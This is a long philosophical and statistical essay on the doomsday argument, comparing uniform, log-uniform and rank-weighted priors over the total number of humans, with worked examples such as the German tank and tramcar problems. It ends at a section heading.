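If you give infinitely many tickets equal credence, the probabilities also depend on the tickets' order. In a finite lottery, you can relabel the tickets without changing any probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* notes. In an infinite one, you would expect the odd-numbered tickets to have a probability of 1/2, and tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on to have 1/4. Bartha reports Norton's example of renumbering the tickets so that 1, 5, 9 and so on receive all the odd numbers. The same tickets then have a probability of 1/4 under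 the old numbers and 1/2 under the new ones. Bartha concludes that you can't rearrange infinitely many tickets freely and expect the probabilities to stay the same. This is less of a problem for totals than for arbitrarily labelled tickets, because totals have a natural order.

### Learning your rank doesn't help

Statisticians often use improper priors anyway. With the uniform prior, you give every total a weight of 1 and apply Bayes' theorem as usual, even though the weights have an infinite sum. Benétreau-Dupin notes that people usually consider this justified if the posterior has a finite sum, so that you can turn it into ordinary credences. Gott's prior, which is proportional to 1/N, gives a posterior with a finite sum, but the uniform prior does not.

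If every total N has a prior weight of 1, the posterior weight of each total from the birth rank r upwards is its likelihood, 1/N, and the sum of these weights grows without limit.

Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, groups the totals by factors of ten. The weights between r and 10r add up to about 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, and so do the weights between 10r and 100r and in every later group. Since there are infinitely many such groups, no finite group of totals has a positive share of the combined weight. Your rank rules out totals below 100 billion but leaves you with zero credence that N is below a trillion, or below any other number.

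The doomsday shift still appears when you compare two individual totals, since 200 billion has a thousand times the weight of 200 trillion. But there are a thousand times as many totals between 200 trillion and 400 trillion as between 200 billion and 400 billion. The weights in each range add up to about 0.69, so given your rank, you have no reason to prefer the lower range.

Lampton concludes that the doomsday argument has no predictive power. This is right for someone with an unlimited uniform prior, but he also thinks we must have that prior because we have no information about N. Leslie's version starts from information about actual dangers, so this objection doesn't affect it. Lampton is also inconsistent about urns. He calculates that drawing ball 7 makes an urn of ten balls ten times as likely as an urn of 100, but later says that one draw leaves the big and small urns equally likely.

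Bradley and Fitelson avoid the infinite sum by assuming a known, finite upper limit on totals. They add that you could drop this assumption if you only wanted to know which hypotheses your rank supports more strongly, not how probable they are afterwards. That is a reasonable way to state the argument, but it gives no forecast.

### Adding a ceiling

Suppose you are certain that N is no larger than some ceiling M, and you give every total up to M the same credence. This is a proper prior, so the posterior is proper too. The sum of 1/N from r to n is very close to the natural logarithm of n/r when r is large, which gives:

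P(N is at most n, given rank r) ≈ ln(n/r) / ln(M/r)

The posterior median is the value of n that makes this 1/2. Then ln(n/r) is half of ln(M/r), so n/r is the square root of M/r, and:

median = √(rM)

The table uses r = 100 billion. Its last column gives your credence that at least half of all the people who will ever live have already been born.

| Ceiling M | Posterior median of N | Credence that N is at most 20r (2 trillion) | Credence that N is at most 2r |
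| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 3.2 trillion | 43% | 10% |
| 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 14% | 3.3% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁵⁵ | 1.5% | 0.3% |

At 130 million births a year, humanity would reach the median total in about 24,000 years with the lowest ceiling, 10¹⁴, and in about 24 million years with a ceiling of 10²⁰. Both calculations use the same evidence about human history and the same 1/N rule. They differ only in the ceiling, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing one over the other.

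You can't justify the unlimited uniform prior as the limit of these cases either. A commenter on the forum post *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory* argues that an improper prior is legitimate only if its results are the limit of the results from increasingly spread-out proper priors. As you raise the ceiling, your credence that N is below any given number falls towards zero. In the limit, you would be certain that N is larger than every number you could name, which is de Finetti's result again.

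Korb and Oliver used the upper limit to object to the doomsday argument. If the predicted population seems uncomfortably small, they pointed out, you can make it as large as you like by considering more hypotheses. Bostrom replies that this would work against any forecast of extinction. Someone who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have dismissed the fear by considering larger possible populations. He concludes that the prior has to come from evidence about actual threats, and that the uniform prior is a bad approximation to it. He finds it obvious that a total between 100 and 500 billion is much more probable than one in a similarly wide range starting at 10²⁰. That seems right, but it is a reason to reject indifference over totals, which Leslie's version of the argument doesn't need.

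Bostrom also shows that the doomsday shift still occurs in Korb and Oliver's own example. They gave equal credence to totals of 1 billion, 2 billion and so on up to 2,048 billion, and assumed a rank of 60 billion. Ruling out the totals below 60 billion leaves an average of 1,054 billion, and the 1/N factor lowers this to 562 billion. (Bostrom gives the first average as 994 billion, but that counts only the people born after the 60 billionth.) The shift is also large in the table, where, with a ceiling of 100 trillion, your credence that N is at most 2 trillion is 1.9% if you only rule out totals below your rank and 43% if you also apply the 1/N rule.

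Korb and Oliver thought that a sample of one is too small to change your beliefs much, unless you artificially restrict the hypotheses, for example to two. Bostrom replies that one observation can make an enormous difference. If you learned that your rank was 200 billion, you would rule out every total below that. Both sides have a point. A single rank can change your credences a great deal, but with a uniform prior it can't give you a forecast that doesn't depend on the upper limit.

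The blog post *German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World* gives a more everyday example. You get a parking ticket from warden number 347 in an unfamiliar city whose traffic wardens are numbered consecutively, and you want to estimate how many wardens there are. When the writer asked an audience of astronomers, most said you could infer only that there are at least 347. The writer adopts a uniform prior with an unspecified upper limit and says that a reasonable best guess is twice the observed number, or 694. But this doesn't follow from a uniform prior. If the upper limit is 10,000 wardens, the posterior median is about 1,860, and if it is a million, about 18,600. Doubling the number gives the median for Gott's prior, which favours small totals from the start.

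Durations have the same problem. The Berlin Wall was eight years old when Gott saw it. If you had given equal credence to every total lifetime up to 100 years, your posterior median for its lifetime would have been 28 years, which happens to be how long it lasted. With a limit of 1,000 years, the median would have been 89. *The Doomsday Argument* discusses such a uniform prior as a favourable setting for Gott's method, but notes that if your visit could have fallen before the Wall went up or after it came down, finding it standing is some evidence that it lasts a long time, which Gott's method ignores.

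### A ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰

In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a uniform prior to argue that the doomsday argument is less alarming than it looks. The usual version compares only two totals, such as 100 billion and 100 trillion, so he spreads his prior evenly over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰.

The posterior credence in each total is then c/N, where c is a constant. A total of exactly 100 billion is still a thousand times as probable as exactly 100 trillion, but only about as probable as a total within 500 of 100 trillion, since that range contains about a thousand totals. Schwarz doubts that this should disturb anyone.

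He also points out that this posterior makes us much more likely to be in the first half of humanity than in the second. You are in the second half if N is less than twice your rank, which has a probability of only about 0.3% with his ceiling. As he says, this seems unduly optimistic, because half the people in any possible history are in the second half.

The two figures are consistent because his prior makes an enormous rank almost certain. Before you learn your rank, you are 50% confident of being in the second half, but also almost certain that your rank is far above 10⁹⁰. With a ceiling of M, the probability of a rank no higher than r is (r/M) × (1 + ln(M/r)). For r = 100 billion, this is about 0.8% with a ceiling of 100 trillion, 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 10²⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ with 10¹⁰⁰. The optimism therefore comes from a prior that makes a rank as low as ours extremely improbable.

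You might therefore treat the ceiling as uncertain and update on your rank. If you initially gave equal credence to ceilings of 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰, a rank of 100 billion would favour the lower one by about 330,000 to 1. But you would need a prior over all possible ceilings, and giving each the same credence is another infinite lottery.

Schwarz thinks that allowing a wide range of totals doesn't entirely solve the problem. He imagines a device that will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure humanity's survival for millions of years if it is odd. There are more or less only two possibilities here, and equal credence in even and odd is reasonable. Given our early birth rank, the 1/N rule then makes it almost certain that the digit is even. He finds this unreasonable, and the choice of upper limit can't account for it.

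### Redescribing the total

Even if everyone agreed on the limits, a uniform prior would depend on how you described the total. Suppose that N is between 100 billion and 100 trillion. If you spread your credence evenly over N, the probability that N is below one trillion is 0.9%, because the totals below one trillion make up less than a hundredth of the range. If you spread it evenly over the logarithm of N, the probability is one third, because the range covers three factors of ten and one of them lies below a trillion.

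You could also describe each total by the fraction of all people who have been born so far. With 100 billion past births, this fraction runs from 0.001 to 1. N is below one trillion if the fraction is above 0.1, so spreading your confidence evenly over the fractions makes you about 90% sure that N is below one trillion. All three descriptions cover the same possible histories, just as length, area and volume describe the same cubes.

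The 1/N rule also relates the three answers. Multiplying an even spread over N by 1/N gives an even spread over the logarithm of N, and multiplying by 1/N again gives an even spread over the fraction. So a credence about the total that is described as "evenly spread" could be one person's prior and another's posterior, and two readings of the phrase can differ by the whole doomsday shift.

### German tanks

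During the Second World War, the Allies estimated how many tanks Germany was making from the serial numbers on captured or destroyed ones. The numbers on some parts, such as gearboxes, ran in unbroken sequences, so a high number implied that the factories had made at least that many. For the period from June 1940 to September 1942, conventional intelligence put production at about 1,400 tanks a month, while the estimate from serial numbers was 246. German records later showed it was 245.

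In the German tank problem, a factory has numbered its tanks from 1 to N, and you estimate N from k tanks captured at random. If you capture one tank, the likelihood is 1/N, just as it is for birth rank, and a uniform prior with no upper limit gives you no forecast. But each further tank multiplies the likelihood by roughly 1/N, so if the highest serial number is m, the posterior weight of each total N from m upwards is roughly proportional to 1/Nᵏ.

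| Tanks captured | Posterior weight | Credence that N is more than 20m | Median of N | Mean of N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/N | no proper posterior | none | none |
| 2 | 1/N² | 5% | 2m | infinite |
| 3 | 1/N³ | 0.25% | 1.4m | 2m |
| 4 | 1/N⁴ | 0.01% | 1.3m | 1.5m |

With two tanks, the weights have a finite sum, so you no longer need a ceiling. The mean is still infinite, because it is calculated by multiplying each total by its weight, and N × 1/N² is 1/N, which again has an infinite sum. A third tank makes the mean finite. If you capture four tanks with serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the posterior mean is 88.5, and a ceiling of a million would barely change it.

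Collecting more birth ranks would require drawing other humans at random from the whole of history, which you can't do. A friend's rank will be within a few billion of yours, because you could only have met someone who lives at about the same time as you. Historical records would give you lower ranks, and nobody can supply you with a rank from the future. Asking for your own rank again tomorrow would give you the same number.

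Treating your friends' birth ranks as independent draws would lead to absurd conclusions. With 100 friends and an unlimited uniform prior, you would be more than 99.9% confident that N is less than 10% above the highest rank among them. The more people you asked, the more certain you would become that births were about to stop. People in any century could have reached the same conclusion this way.

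The Allies could rely on their sample because they were estimating how many tanks the factories had already made. A tank captured in 1942 might have been any of those in the field, but it couldn't have been one built in 1944, and nobody used its serial number to predict how many tanks Germany would build by the end of the war. If you apply the same method to people alive now, you can at best estimate how many people have been born so far, but the doomsday argument needs a draw that could have produced someone who hasn't been born yet.

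*German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World* makes a related objection to treating even your own rank as a random draw. A well-informed alien geneticist could tell from your DNA that you are an early human, and everything else about you depends on when you were born. The paper accepts the inference about the wardens, since you might have met any of them outside your hotel, but considers the inference about birth rank irrelevant given this kind of background knowledge. A defender of the 1/N rule can reply that you are supposed to set this knowledge aside. That may justify the factor of 1/N, but you still have only one draw, and the forecast from one draw and a uniform prior depends on the prior's upper limit.

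## Priors that favour smaller totals: scale invariance and growth models

If you give every total up to 100 trillion the same credence, you are 90% confident, before taking your rank into account, that more than 10 trillion people will ever live. That is too strong an opinion to count as ignorance. Many statisticians therefore express ignorance about a positive quantity with the log-uniform prior, which is proportional to 1/N. It gives the range from a to b a weight of ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a, so the range from 1 to 10 billion gets as much weight as the range from 10 to 100 billion, or from 1 to 10 trillion.

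This prior has the same form as the 1/N rule, but it describes your credence in the total itself, not in your rank.

### Ignorance of scale

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, sets out a derivation that he takes from Jaynes. Let w(T) be your prior density for the duration T of some process. If you multiply every duration by a constant α, the same credence covers a range α times as long, so the density at αT is w(T)/α. If you know as little about the multiplied durations as about the original ones, you should use the same density w for both. This gives:

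w(αT) = w(T)/α for every positive α

Setting T to 1 shows that w(α) is w(1)/α, so the density is proportional to 1/T.

A prior proportional to 1/T requires that the range from 1 to 2 years get the same weight as the range from 10 to 20 years. That is plausible if you have no idea of the scale, but it is a form of indifference between orders of magnitude, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the choice between years and days is arbitrary. If you switch from years to days, an even spread stays even, and a density proportional to 1/T² stays proportional to 1/T². The switch only multiplies the weights by a constant, which cancels in Bayes' theorem.

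A further difficulty is that the total number of people must be a whole number and at least one. Villa and Walker (2014), in *A cautionary note on the discrete uniform prior for the binomial N*, object that scale invariance has no meaning for whole numbers. It does hold very nearly for large ones. If you count people in batches of a thousand, the 1/N weights within the mth batch add up to about ln(m/(m − 1)), which is very close to 1/m when m is large. At 100 billion people, the two differ by less than one part in 100 million.

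The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have an infinite sum, so the prior is improper. Buch raised this objection to Gott in *Nature*, and Gott replied that the posterior has a finite sum. Caves, who rejects most of Gott's argument, thinks this reply is correct.

You can also avoid the infinite sum at little cost. Villa (2013), in *An Objective Bayesian Approach for Discrete Scenarios*, describes a proper prior that Jorma Rissanen derived from the length of the shortest code for a whole number. Writing N in binary takes about log₂ N digits. You must also state how many digits there are, which takes about log₂ log₂ N more, and so on. A code of length L corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −L, which gives:

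prior ∝ 1/N × 1/log₂ N × 1/log₂ log₂ N × ...

The series of factors stops when the next logarithm would be negative. For N in the trillions, the extra factors change so slowly that the result hardly differs from the log-uniform one. With r = 100 billion and the 1/N rule, the median total is about 1.9r and the 95% bound is about 17r, compared with 2r and 20r for the log-uniform prior.

### The tramcar problem

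The best-known application of this prior is to a puzzle that the mathematician Max Newman suggested to Harold Jeffreys. O'Reilly's *The tramcar problem* quotes Jeffreys's account, in which a traveller changes trains at a town he has only just heard of, and the first thing he sees is a tramcar numbered 100. The puzzle is what he can infer about the number of tramcars in the town, assuming they are numbered consecutively from 1.

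Jeffreys favoured a prior proportional to 1/N for a whole number N with no upper limit. If a traveller sees tram number 100 and was equally likely to see any of the town's trams, the likelihood is 1/N, so the posterior is proportional to 1/N² for N of 100 or more. The traveller should be about 50% confident that the town has no more than 200 trams, and about 5% confident that it has more than 2,000. The most probable total is 100, but its probability is only 1%.

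Jeffreys borrowed his prior from continuous quantities, and later statisticians have looked for a method that works directly for whole numbers. A common approach is the reference prior, which maximises how much you expect to learn from the data. When there are finitely many possible values, it usually gives each one equal probability. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2012), in *Objective Priors for Discrete Parameter Spaces*, consider this questionable when the values have a structure, and recommend embedding the problem in a continuous one with the same structure. A draw from the numbers 1 to N then becomes a draw from a line running from 0 to N, and the reference prior for the line's length is proportional to 1/N.

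This method has four versions, and they don't always agree. To estimate the number of trials from the number of successes, Berger and colleagues obtain two priors and recommend 1/N because it is simpler. Villa and Walker think that too arbitrary and ask why one shouldn't use 1/N² or 1/N³. In their example, researchers caught 68 different snowshoe hares over six days, with 145 captures in all. The 1/N prior gives a median of 81.5 hares, and the prior that Villa and Walker prefer gives 81, so the choice hardly matters with that much data. It matters much more with only one birth rank, r, where a prior proportional to 1/N² would lower the median total from 2r to 1.4r and the 95% bound from 20r to 4.5r.

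Villa and Walker's alternative is to weight each value by how much you would lose if you left it off the list and it was the true one. They measure the loss by how badly the nearest remaining value would predict the data. For birth ranks, it is easy to work out. If the total is N, each rank has probability 1/N. Smaller totals are no substitute, since they make some of these ranks impossible, so the nearest remaining value is N + 1, which gives each rank 1/(N + 1). The average logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is ln((N + 1)/N). Their formula takes the exponential of this and subtracts 1:

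(N + 1)/N − 1 = 1/N

The method proposed to replace the 1/N prior leads back to that prior when the data are a draw from 1 to N.

Because the two methods agree, 1/N is the natural default prior for someone who knows only that a number was drawn at random from an unknown range. But both methods derive the prior from the likelihood, so they assume that each birth rank has probability 1/N when the total is N. Someone who rejects that assumption can't use them to justify the prior. It is also odd for your opinion about how many people will ever live to depend on the kind of evidence you are about to receive.

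### Gott's posterior

Gott's forecast for births follows from the same two steps. Benétreau-Dupin sets them out with the prior written as k/N, where k is a constant that later cancels:

prior × likelihood = k/N × 1/N = k/N², for N of at least r

Treating N as continuous, the area under k/N² from r upwards is k/r. Dividing by it gives the posterior density:

p(N given r) = r/N²

Your credence that N is at most x is the area under this curve from r to x, which is 1 − r/x. It is 50% at x = 2r and 95% at x = 20r. With 100 billion births so far, the median total is 200 billion, and you are 95% confident that N is at most 2 trillion.

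The same result follows if, once you know r, you give equal credence to every value of the fraction r/N. The fraction is below u exactly when N is above r/u, so your credence that N is above r/u is u. You should therefore be 50% confident that at least half of all people have already been born. With a uniform prior over totals and a ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰, your confidence was 0.3%.

In a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) warns against confusing this with the similar-looking claim that if you know a process is under way but not how old it is, you are equally likely to be at any point in it, however long it lasts. That claim needs no prior, and Caves considers it trivial, because you can't forecast the end of something without knowing its age. Gott's forecasts need the fraction of the duration that has passed to be evenly spread after you learn the age, and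 this is true at every age only if the prior is proportional to 1/N. His original argument, that there was nothing special about the time of his visit to the Berlin Wall, supports only the trivial claim.

The mean of N is infinite, because multiplying each total by its density gives r/N, and the area under r/N is infinite. Kopf and colleagues point out that adding a ceiling M to the prior makes the mean finite, at about r × ln(M/r), so it grows with the logarithm of the ceiling. The table uses r = 100 billion, and its last column gives your credence, before you learn your rank, that your rank would be 100 billion or lower.

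| Ceiling M | Median of N | 95% bound on N | Mean of N | Prior credence in a rank this low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 200 billion | 2 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 82% |
| 10²⁰ | 200 billion | 2 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 58% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 200 billion | 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 12% |

The median and the 95% bound hardly change, so this prior avoids the main defect of the uniform one. It also doesn't make a rank like ours astonishing. But the expected number of future people, which you might need in order to decide, for example, how much to spend on preventing extinction, depends on the ceiling and is infinite without one. It can be infinite even when there will probably be no more than 2 trillion people.

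### Expecting to be early or late

Benétreau-Dupin finds that Gott's prior still gives a forecast if you expect to be in the first tenth of history instead of being indifferent about your rank. This holds even as your expected position approaches the very beginning.

The forecast persists under the log-uniform prior because learning your birth rank doesn't change your credence about how far through history you are. Suppose h(f) is the density of your credence that you are a fraction f of the way through history, whatever the total N is. The likelihood of rank r is then h(r/N)/N. Multiplying by the prior 1/N gives h(r/N)/N², and changing variables from N to f = r/N gives h(f) again, after normalising. Learning your rank only lets you convert that credence into a number of people.

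Suppose you were certain of being in the first tenth of all people who will ever be born, and thought every position within that tenth equally likely. After learning that your rank is 100 billion, you would be certain that N is above 1 trillion and 95% confident that it is at most 20 trillion, with a median of 2 trillion. If you assumed the first millionth instead, each of these figures would be 100,000 times as large. So you can make a forecast without indifference over ranks, but how large a total you forecast depends entirely on what you assumed about your place in history.

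The prior still matters because it makes your opinion about f independent of r. With a uniform prior over totals, your credence in f after learning your rank would be proportional to h(f)/f, which gives extra weight to early positions. If h is flat down to zero, the sum of h(f)/f is infinite and you get no forecast. If you were certain of being past the first hundredth of history, the sum would be finite and the uniform prior would give a forecast too.

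### Does independence of units rule out a forecast?

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that somebody with no information about the time scale can't make a forecast. He considers a process that has lasted t years and will last T years in total. If your analysis must be the same whether you measure time in days or years, he says, your posterior density must be C(t)/T, where C(t) doesn't depend on T. The area under this curve from any point upwards is infinite, so it gives infinite support to the process ending after any date you name. A uniform prior with no upper limit leads to the same posterior.

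The conclusion doesn't follow from the condition he states. He rescales t and T together, as a change of units must, and requires that the credence in any small interval stay the same. This means that T × p(T given t) must not change when you multiply both numbers by the same constant. A function of two numbers with this property can depend only on their ratio, so the condition allows every posterior of the form:

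p(T given t) = (1/T) × g(T/t)

Gott's posterior, t/T², is the case where g(T/t) is t/T. The Berlin Wall was 8 years old in 1969, so the posterior density at a lifetime of 16 years is 8/16², or 0.031 per year. Calculated in months, it is 96/192², or 0.0026 per month, which is the same density.

You get Norton's C(t)/T only if g is constant, which means that your credences would stay the same if you rescaled T while leaving t alone. But once you know that the Wall is eight years old, you have a time scale of eight years, and you don't have to ignore it just because the choice of units is arbitrary. Norton also considers a much stronger condition, indifference between all possible clocks, which this criticism doesn't affect.

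You can nevertheless reach his posterior. Kopf and colleagues say that if the 1/N prior is reasonable at all, it would be more natural to apply it to the probability that a history has N people, whether or not you are one of them. They reason that finding that you exist multiplies each weight by N, which makes the prior uniform, and learning your rank multiplies it by 1/N. The posterior is then proportional to 1/N and gives no forecast. Caves reaches the same result for durations by treating all starting times as equally likely. A process that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be under way when you look, which cancels the 1/T from not knowing how far through it you are. Your posterior is then your prior with durations shorter than t removed. Getting Gott's forecasts this way would require a prior proportional to 1/T², which scale invariance in Jaynes's strict sense doesn't support.

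Choosing the log-uniform prior doesn't determine whether ignorance of scale yields a forecast. Gott's version produces one only if you combine that prior with the 1/N rule and reject the correction for your own existence.

### Growth that ends in a disaster

You could build a prior from a model of how populations grow and end, instead of starting from ignorance. Kopf and colleagues mention, only as an illustration, that if a population grows exponentially until a random disaster destroys it, its total follows a power law, so the prior is proportional to N^(−s) for some constant s.

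To see why, suppose that the total number of births so far grows at a rate g per year and that the risk of extinction is h per year. The chance of surviving another τ years is e to the power −hτ. In that time the total grows from r to r × e^(gτ). Reaching a total of x × r therefore takes ln(x)/g years, and the chance of getting that far is:

P(N is more than x × r) = x^(−h/g)

The corresponding density is proportional to N^(−s), with s = 1 + h/g. If you also apply the 1/N rule, the exponent h/g increases by 1. The table shows the results for a growth rate of 1% a year.

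| Yearly risk h | Exponent s | 95% bound on N without the 1/N factor | 95% bound with the 1/N factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 10¹³ × r (3,000 years) | 15r (270 years) |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 400r (600 years) | 7.4r (200 years) |
| 1% | 2 | 20r (300 years) | 4.5r (150 years) |
| 2% | 3 | 4.5r (150 years) | 2.7r (100 years) |

With a risk of 0.1% a year, the 1/N factor makes the bound nearly a trillion times smaller. With a risk of 2% a year it makes little difference, because you already expected the end soon. Kopf and colleagues find the same pattern in the mean totals and conclude that the doomsday argument is needed to predict an early end only if s is between 1 and 2.

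The years in the table reflect births growing by 1% a year, which makes the factor of 1/N fall by 1% for each extra year of survival. This has the same effect on your forecast as adding one percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction. Someone who calculated a risk of 0.1% would have to behave as if it were 1.1%. Gott's prior is the limiting case in which the risk is zero and s is 1, so in a population growing at 1% a year, his forecast is the same as that of someone who thinks the yearly risk of extinction is 1%.

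An example from Caves suggests that this addition is wrong. An excited atom has a mean life of 20 minutes, and you learn that it has lasted 15 minutes so far. Its chance of decaying in any given period doesn't depend on its age, so the chance that it lasts another hour is 5%. Gott's rule gives 20%. If you start from the correct distribution but include a factor of 1/T for your position in the atom's lifetime, you get 1.5%. Neither 20% nor 1.5% would match what happened if you watched many such atoms.

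A defender of the 1/N rule can reply that the atom would have been there whether or not you looked at it, whereas you are one of the people in the population you are counting. That is Leslie's reason for refusing the correction for existence, and it is where the two sides differ. But if a large number of populations followed the growth model, 0.1% of those that reached 100 billion births would end in the following year.

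The model is also too simple for our own population. If the total so far is 100 billion, 1% annual growth would require a billion births next year, about eight times the actual number. If births instead start at 130 million a year and grow by 1% a year, the 95% bounds become about 10¹² × r without the 1/N factor and 7r with it.

Growth also reintroduces the problem of redescription, because scale invariance doesn't determine whether the log-uniform prior should be over births or over years. If the number of births grows exponentially, its logarithm is proportional to time. A log-uniform prior over births is then a uniform prior over years, and gives as much weight to the end coming in the next 230 years as in any later period of the same length. A log-uniform prior over years would instead give births a density proportional to 1/(N × log N).

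### Someone who has evidence

Caves concludes that Gott's rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scale. He imagines coming across a woman's fiftieth birthday party by chance. By Gott's rule, she has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In his second example, terrorists tell a prisoner that poison gas will fill his cell 30 minutes after a timer starts. When the prisoner sees that the timer has been running for 20 minutes, the rule gives him a two in three chance of at least another ten minutes, but he knows that he has exactly ten.

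These cases count against the log-uniform prior, not the 1/N rule. The prisoner's prior puts all his credence on 30 minutes, so multiplying it by 1/30 changes nothing. Norton gives an example in which knowing the scale changes what an age implies. Oaks live for 400 to 500 years on average, so your forecasts for a 100-day-old oak and a 100-year-old oak should differ in more than their units.

The same goes for humanity because, as Bostrom objected to Gott, we know a good deal that bears on its future. Gott said that his range for *Homo sapiens* was interesting because it gave a total lifetime comparable to those of other species. If those lifetimes are relevant, they supply a time scale and belong in the prior.

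Schwarz gives growth as an example of such information. If all you know about a colony of 100 million bacteria is that its numbers have doubled hourly for several days, he thinks it is hard to say what your credences about its eventual total should be, but they shouldn't be flat, because we expect trends to continue. The log-uniform prior does no better, because combined with the 1/N factor it would make you 50% confident that the total number of bacteria will never double again, which means that growth is about to stop. If the colony started from one cell, the same reasoning would have given a 50% chance of stopping before each of the roughly 27 doublings needed to reach 100 million. Schwarz infers that past growth in the human population favours larger totals, but he adds that we also know exponential growth can't go on for long, and that it is very hard to say what all our evidence supports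 overall.

That difficulty is the best reason for keeping something like Gott's prior. Someone with evidence about humanity's prospects may still be unable to state the yearly risk of extinction, even to the nearest factor of ten. Gott replied to Buch along these lines. If a process has a constant risk of ending, and you spread your credence evenly over the logarithm of that risk, the prior for its duration is proportional to 1/T. The log-uniform prior over durations then follows from ignorance about the risk, and people plausibly are very uncertain about that.

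But nobody is uncertain over an infinite range of risks. Suppose you think the yearly risk is between one in a million and one in a hundred, with the same credence for each factor of ten, and that births stay at 130 million a year. Without the 1/N factor, your median for how much longer humanity will last is about 5,600 years, and with it, about 260 years. Reducing the lower limit to one in a hundred million would raise the first figure to about 56,000 years. So you still need evidence to set the limits, and if you use it, you are no longer applying the principle of indifference to the totals.

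## Indifference over pairs of total and rank

The uniform and log-uniform priors describe ignorance before you learn your rank, and neither makes the remaining totals equally likely afterwards. Under the 1/N rule, a prior proportional to N does.

### The prior that leaves every total equally likely

Learning your rank r rules out totals below r and multiplies your credence in each of the others by 1/N. For some constants c and k, and every N from r upwards:

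posterior(N) = c × prior(N) / N

posterior(N) is the same for every N exactly when prior(N) = k × N

So if you accept the 1/N rule and give every total equal credence now, you must have started with a prior proportional to N.

Treating every possible combination of total and rank as equally likely gives a prior proportional to the total, N, which strongly favors large totals. With a ceiling of 100 trillion, this prior assigns a 99% probability to more than 10 trillion people ever living, compared with 90% for the uniform prior.

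### Three totals and six pairs

Suppose you are certain that one, two or three people will ever live, and you don't know which of them you are. A rank-total pair is a possibility that specifies both your birth rank and the total, such as "there are three people and I am number 2". There are six pairs, because a total of one allows one rank, a total of two allows two, and a total of three allows three.

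You could give each total a credence of 1/3 and divide it equally among that total's ranks, as the doomsday argument does with a uniform prior. You could instead give each of the six pairs 1/6, or give each rank 1/3 and divide it equally among the totals large enough to include that rank. The table gives the resulting credences in eighteenths.

| Total | Rank | Totals first, then ranks | All pairs equal | Ranks first, then totals |
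| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If you learn that you are number 1, only the three pairs with rank 1 remain. Starting with totals then gives credences of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 to totals of one, two and three. Giving all the pairs equal credence leaves each total with 1/3. Starting with ranks also leaves each total with 1/3, but it breaks the 1/N rule. Given a total of three, the ranks have credences of 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, so you would probably be the last of the three people. Of these methods, only equal credence in the pairs satisfies the 1/N rule and leaves the totals equally likely once you learn that you are number 1.

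Giving equal credence to the totals and also to the ranks doesn't avoid the choice, because it would make you certain that you were the last person. If the total is at most 3, the average total and the average rank would both be 2. Your rank can't be larger than the total, so the averages can match only if your rank is certain to equal the total. The same is true for any other ceiling.

With a large ceiling, starting from ranks noticeably breaks the 1/N rule only for large totals. If the ceiling is 100 trillion and the total is 200 billion, the last rank is 0.2% more probable than the first. If the total is the full 100 trillion, the last rank is 100 trillion times as probable as the first. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine deliberately favouring certain positions as a response to Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived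 observers that form by chance and may have memories like yours, but false. If there are enough of them, spreading your credence evenly over positions threatens to make you think you are one. They find that a bias helps with this problem but leads to puzzles about how your credences should follow known chances and your own expected future credences.

You might choose the pairs because they divide the possibilities most finely, with each pair specifying both the total and your rank. But the three pairs with a total of three describe the same history and differ only in which of its people you are. If indifference applies to ways the world could be, there are three possibilities, not six. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) draws on Bertrand's paradox to argue that indifference over one's own position is not an a priori principle of rationality, and that no way of assigning credences purely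 about one's position is rationally compelling. The three-person example supports this view to some extent, because indifference gives different answers even with only six possibilities.

### Self-indication as a rule for pairs

Giving every pair equal credence is a special case of the self-indication assumption, under which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of people in them. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell, 2022) states the assumption as a procedure. You start with a credence in each possible world, described without reference to yourself, and give every position in a world the full credence of that world. You then set to zero the credence of every position that your evidence rules out, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

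In the three-person example, each history starts with a credence of 1/3, so each of the six pairs gets 1/3. These credences add up to 2, so rescaling gives each pair 1/6. In general, let the base prior be your credence that a history has N people, whether or not you are one of them. Each pair's credence is proportional to the base prior of its history, so all pairs get equal credence if the base prior is uniform.

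The self-sampling assumption instead divides a world's credence among all the positions in it. Isaacs and colleagues compare the two rules using three equally probable worlds. The first contains one person in a black room, the second contains one person in a white room, and the third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. Suppose you find yourself in a black room. Under self-sampling, your credence should be 3/5 that you are alone and 2/5 that you are in the three-person world. Under self-indication, the credences are 1/3 and 2/3, because the three-person world has twice as many people in black rooms as the first world.

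Self-indication weights each world by the number of people in it who fit all of your evidence. Before you know your rank, that number is N. Once you learn that your rank is r, the number is one in every world that reaches rank r, because exactly one person there has that rank. Neal's method of conditioning on everything you remember gives the same result for birth ranks.

### The cancellation

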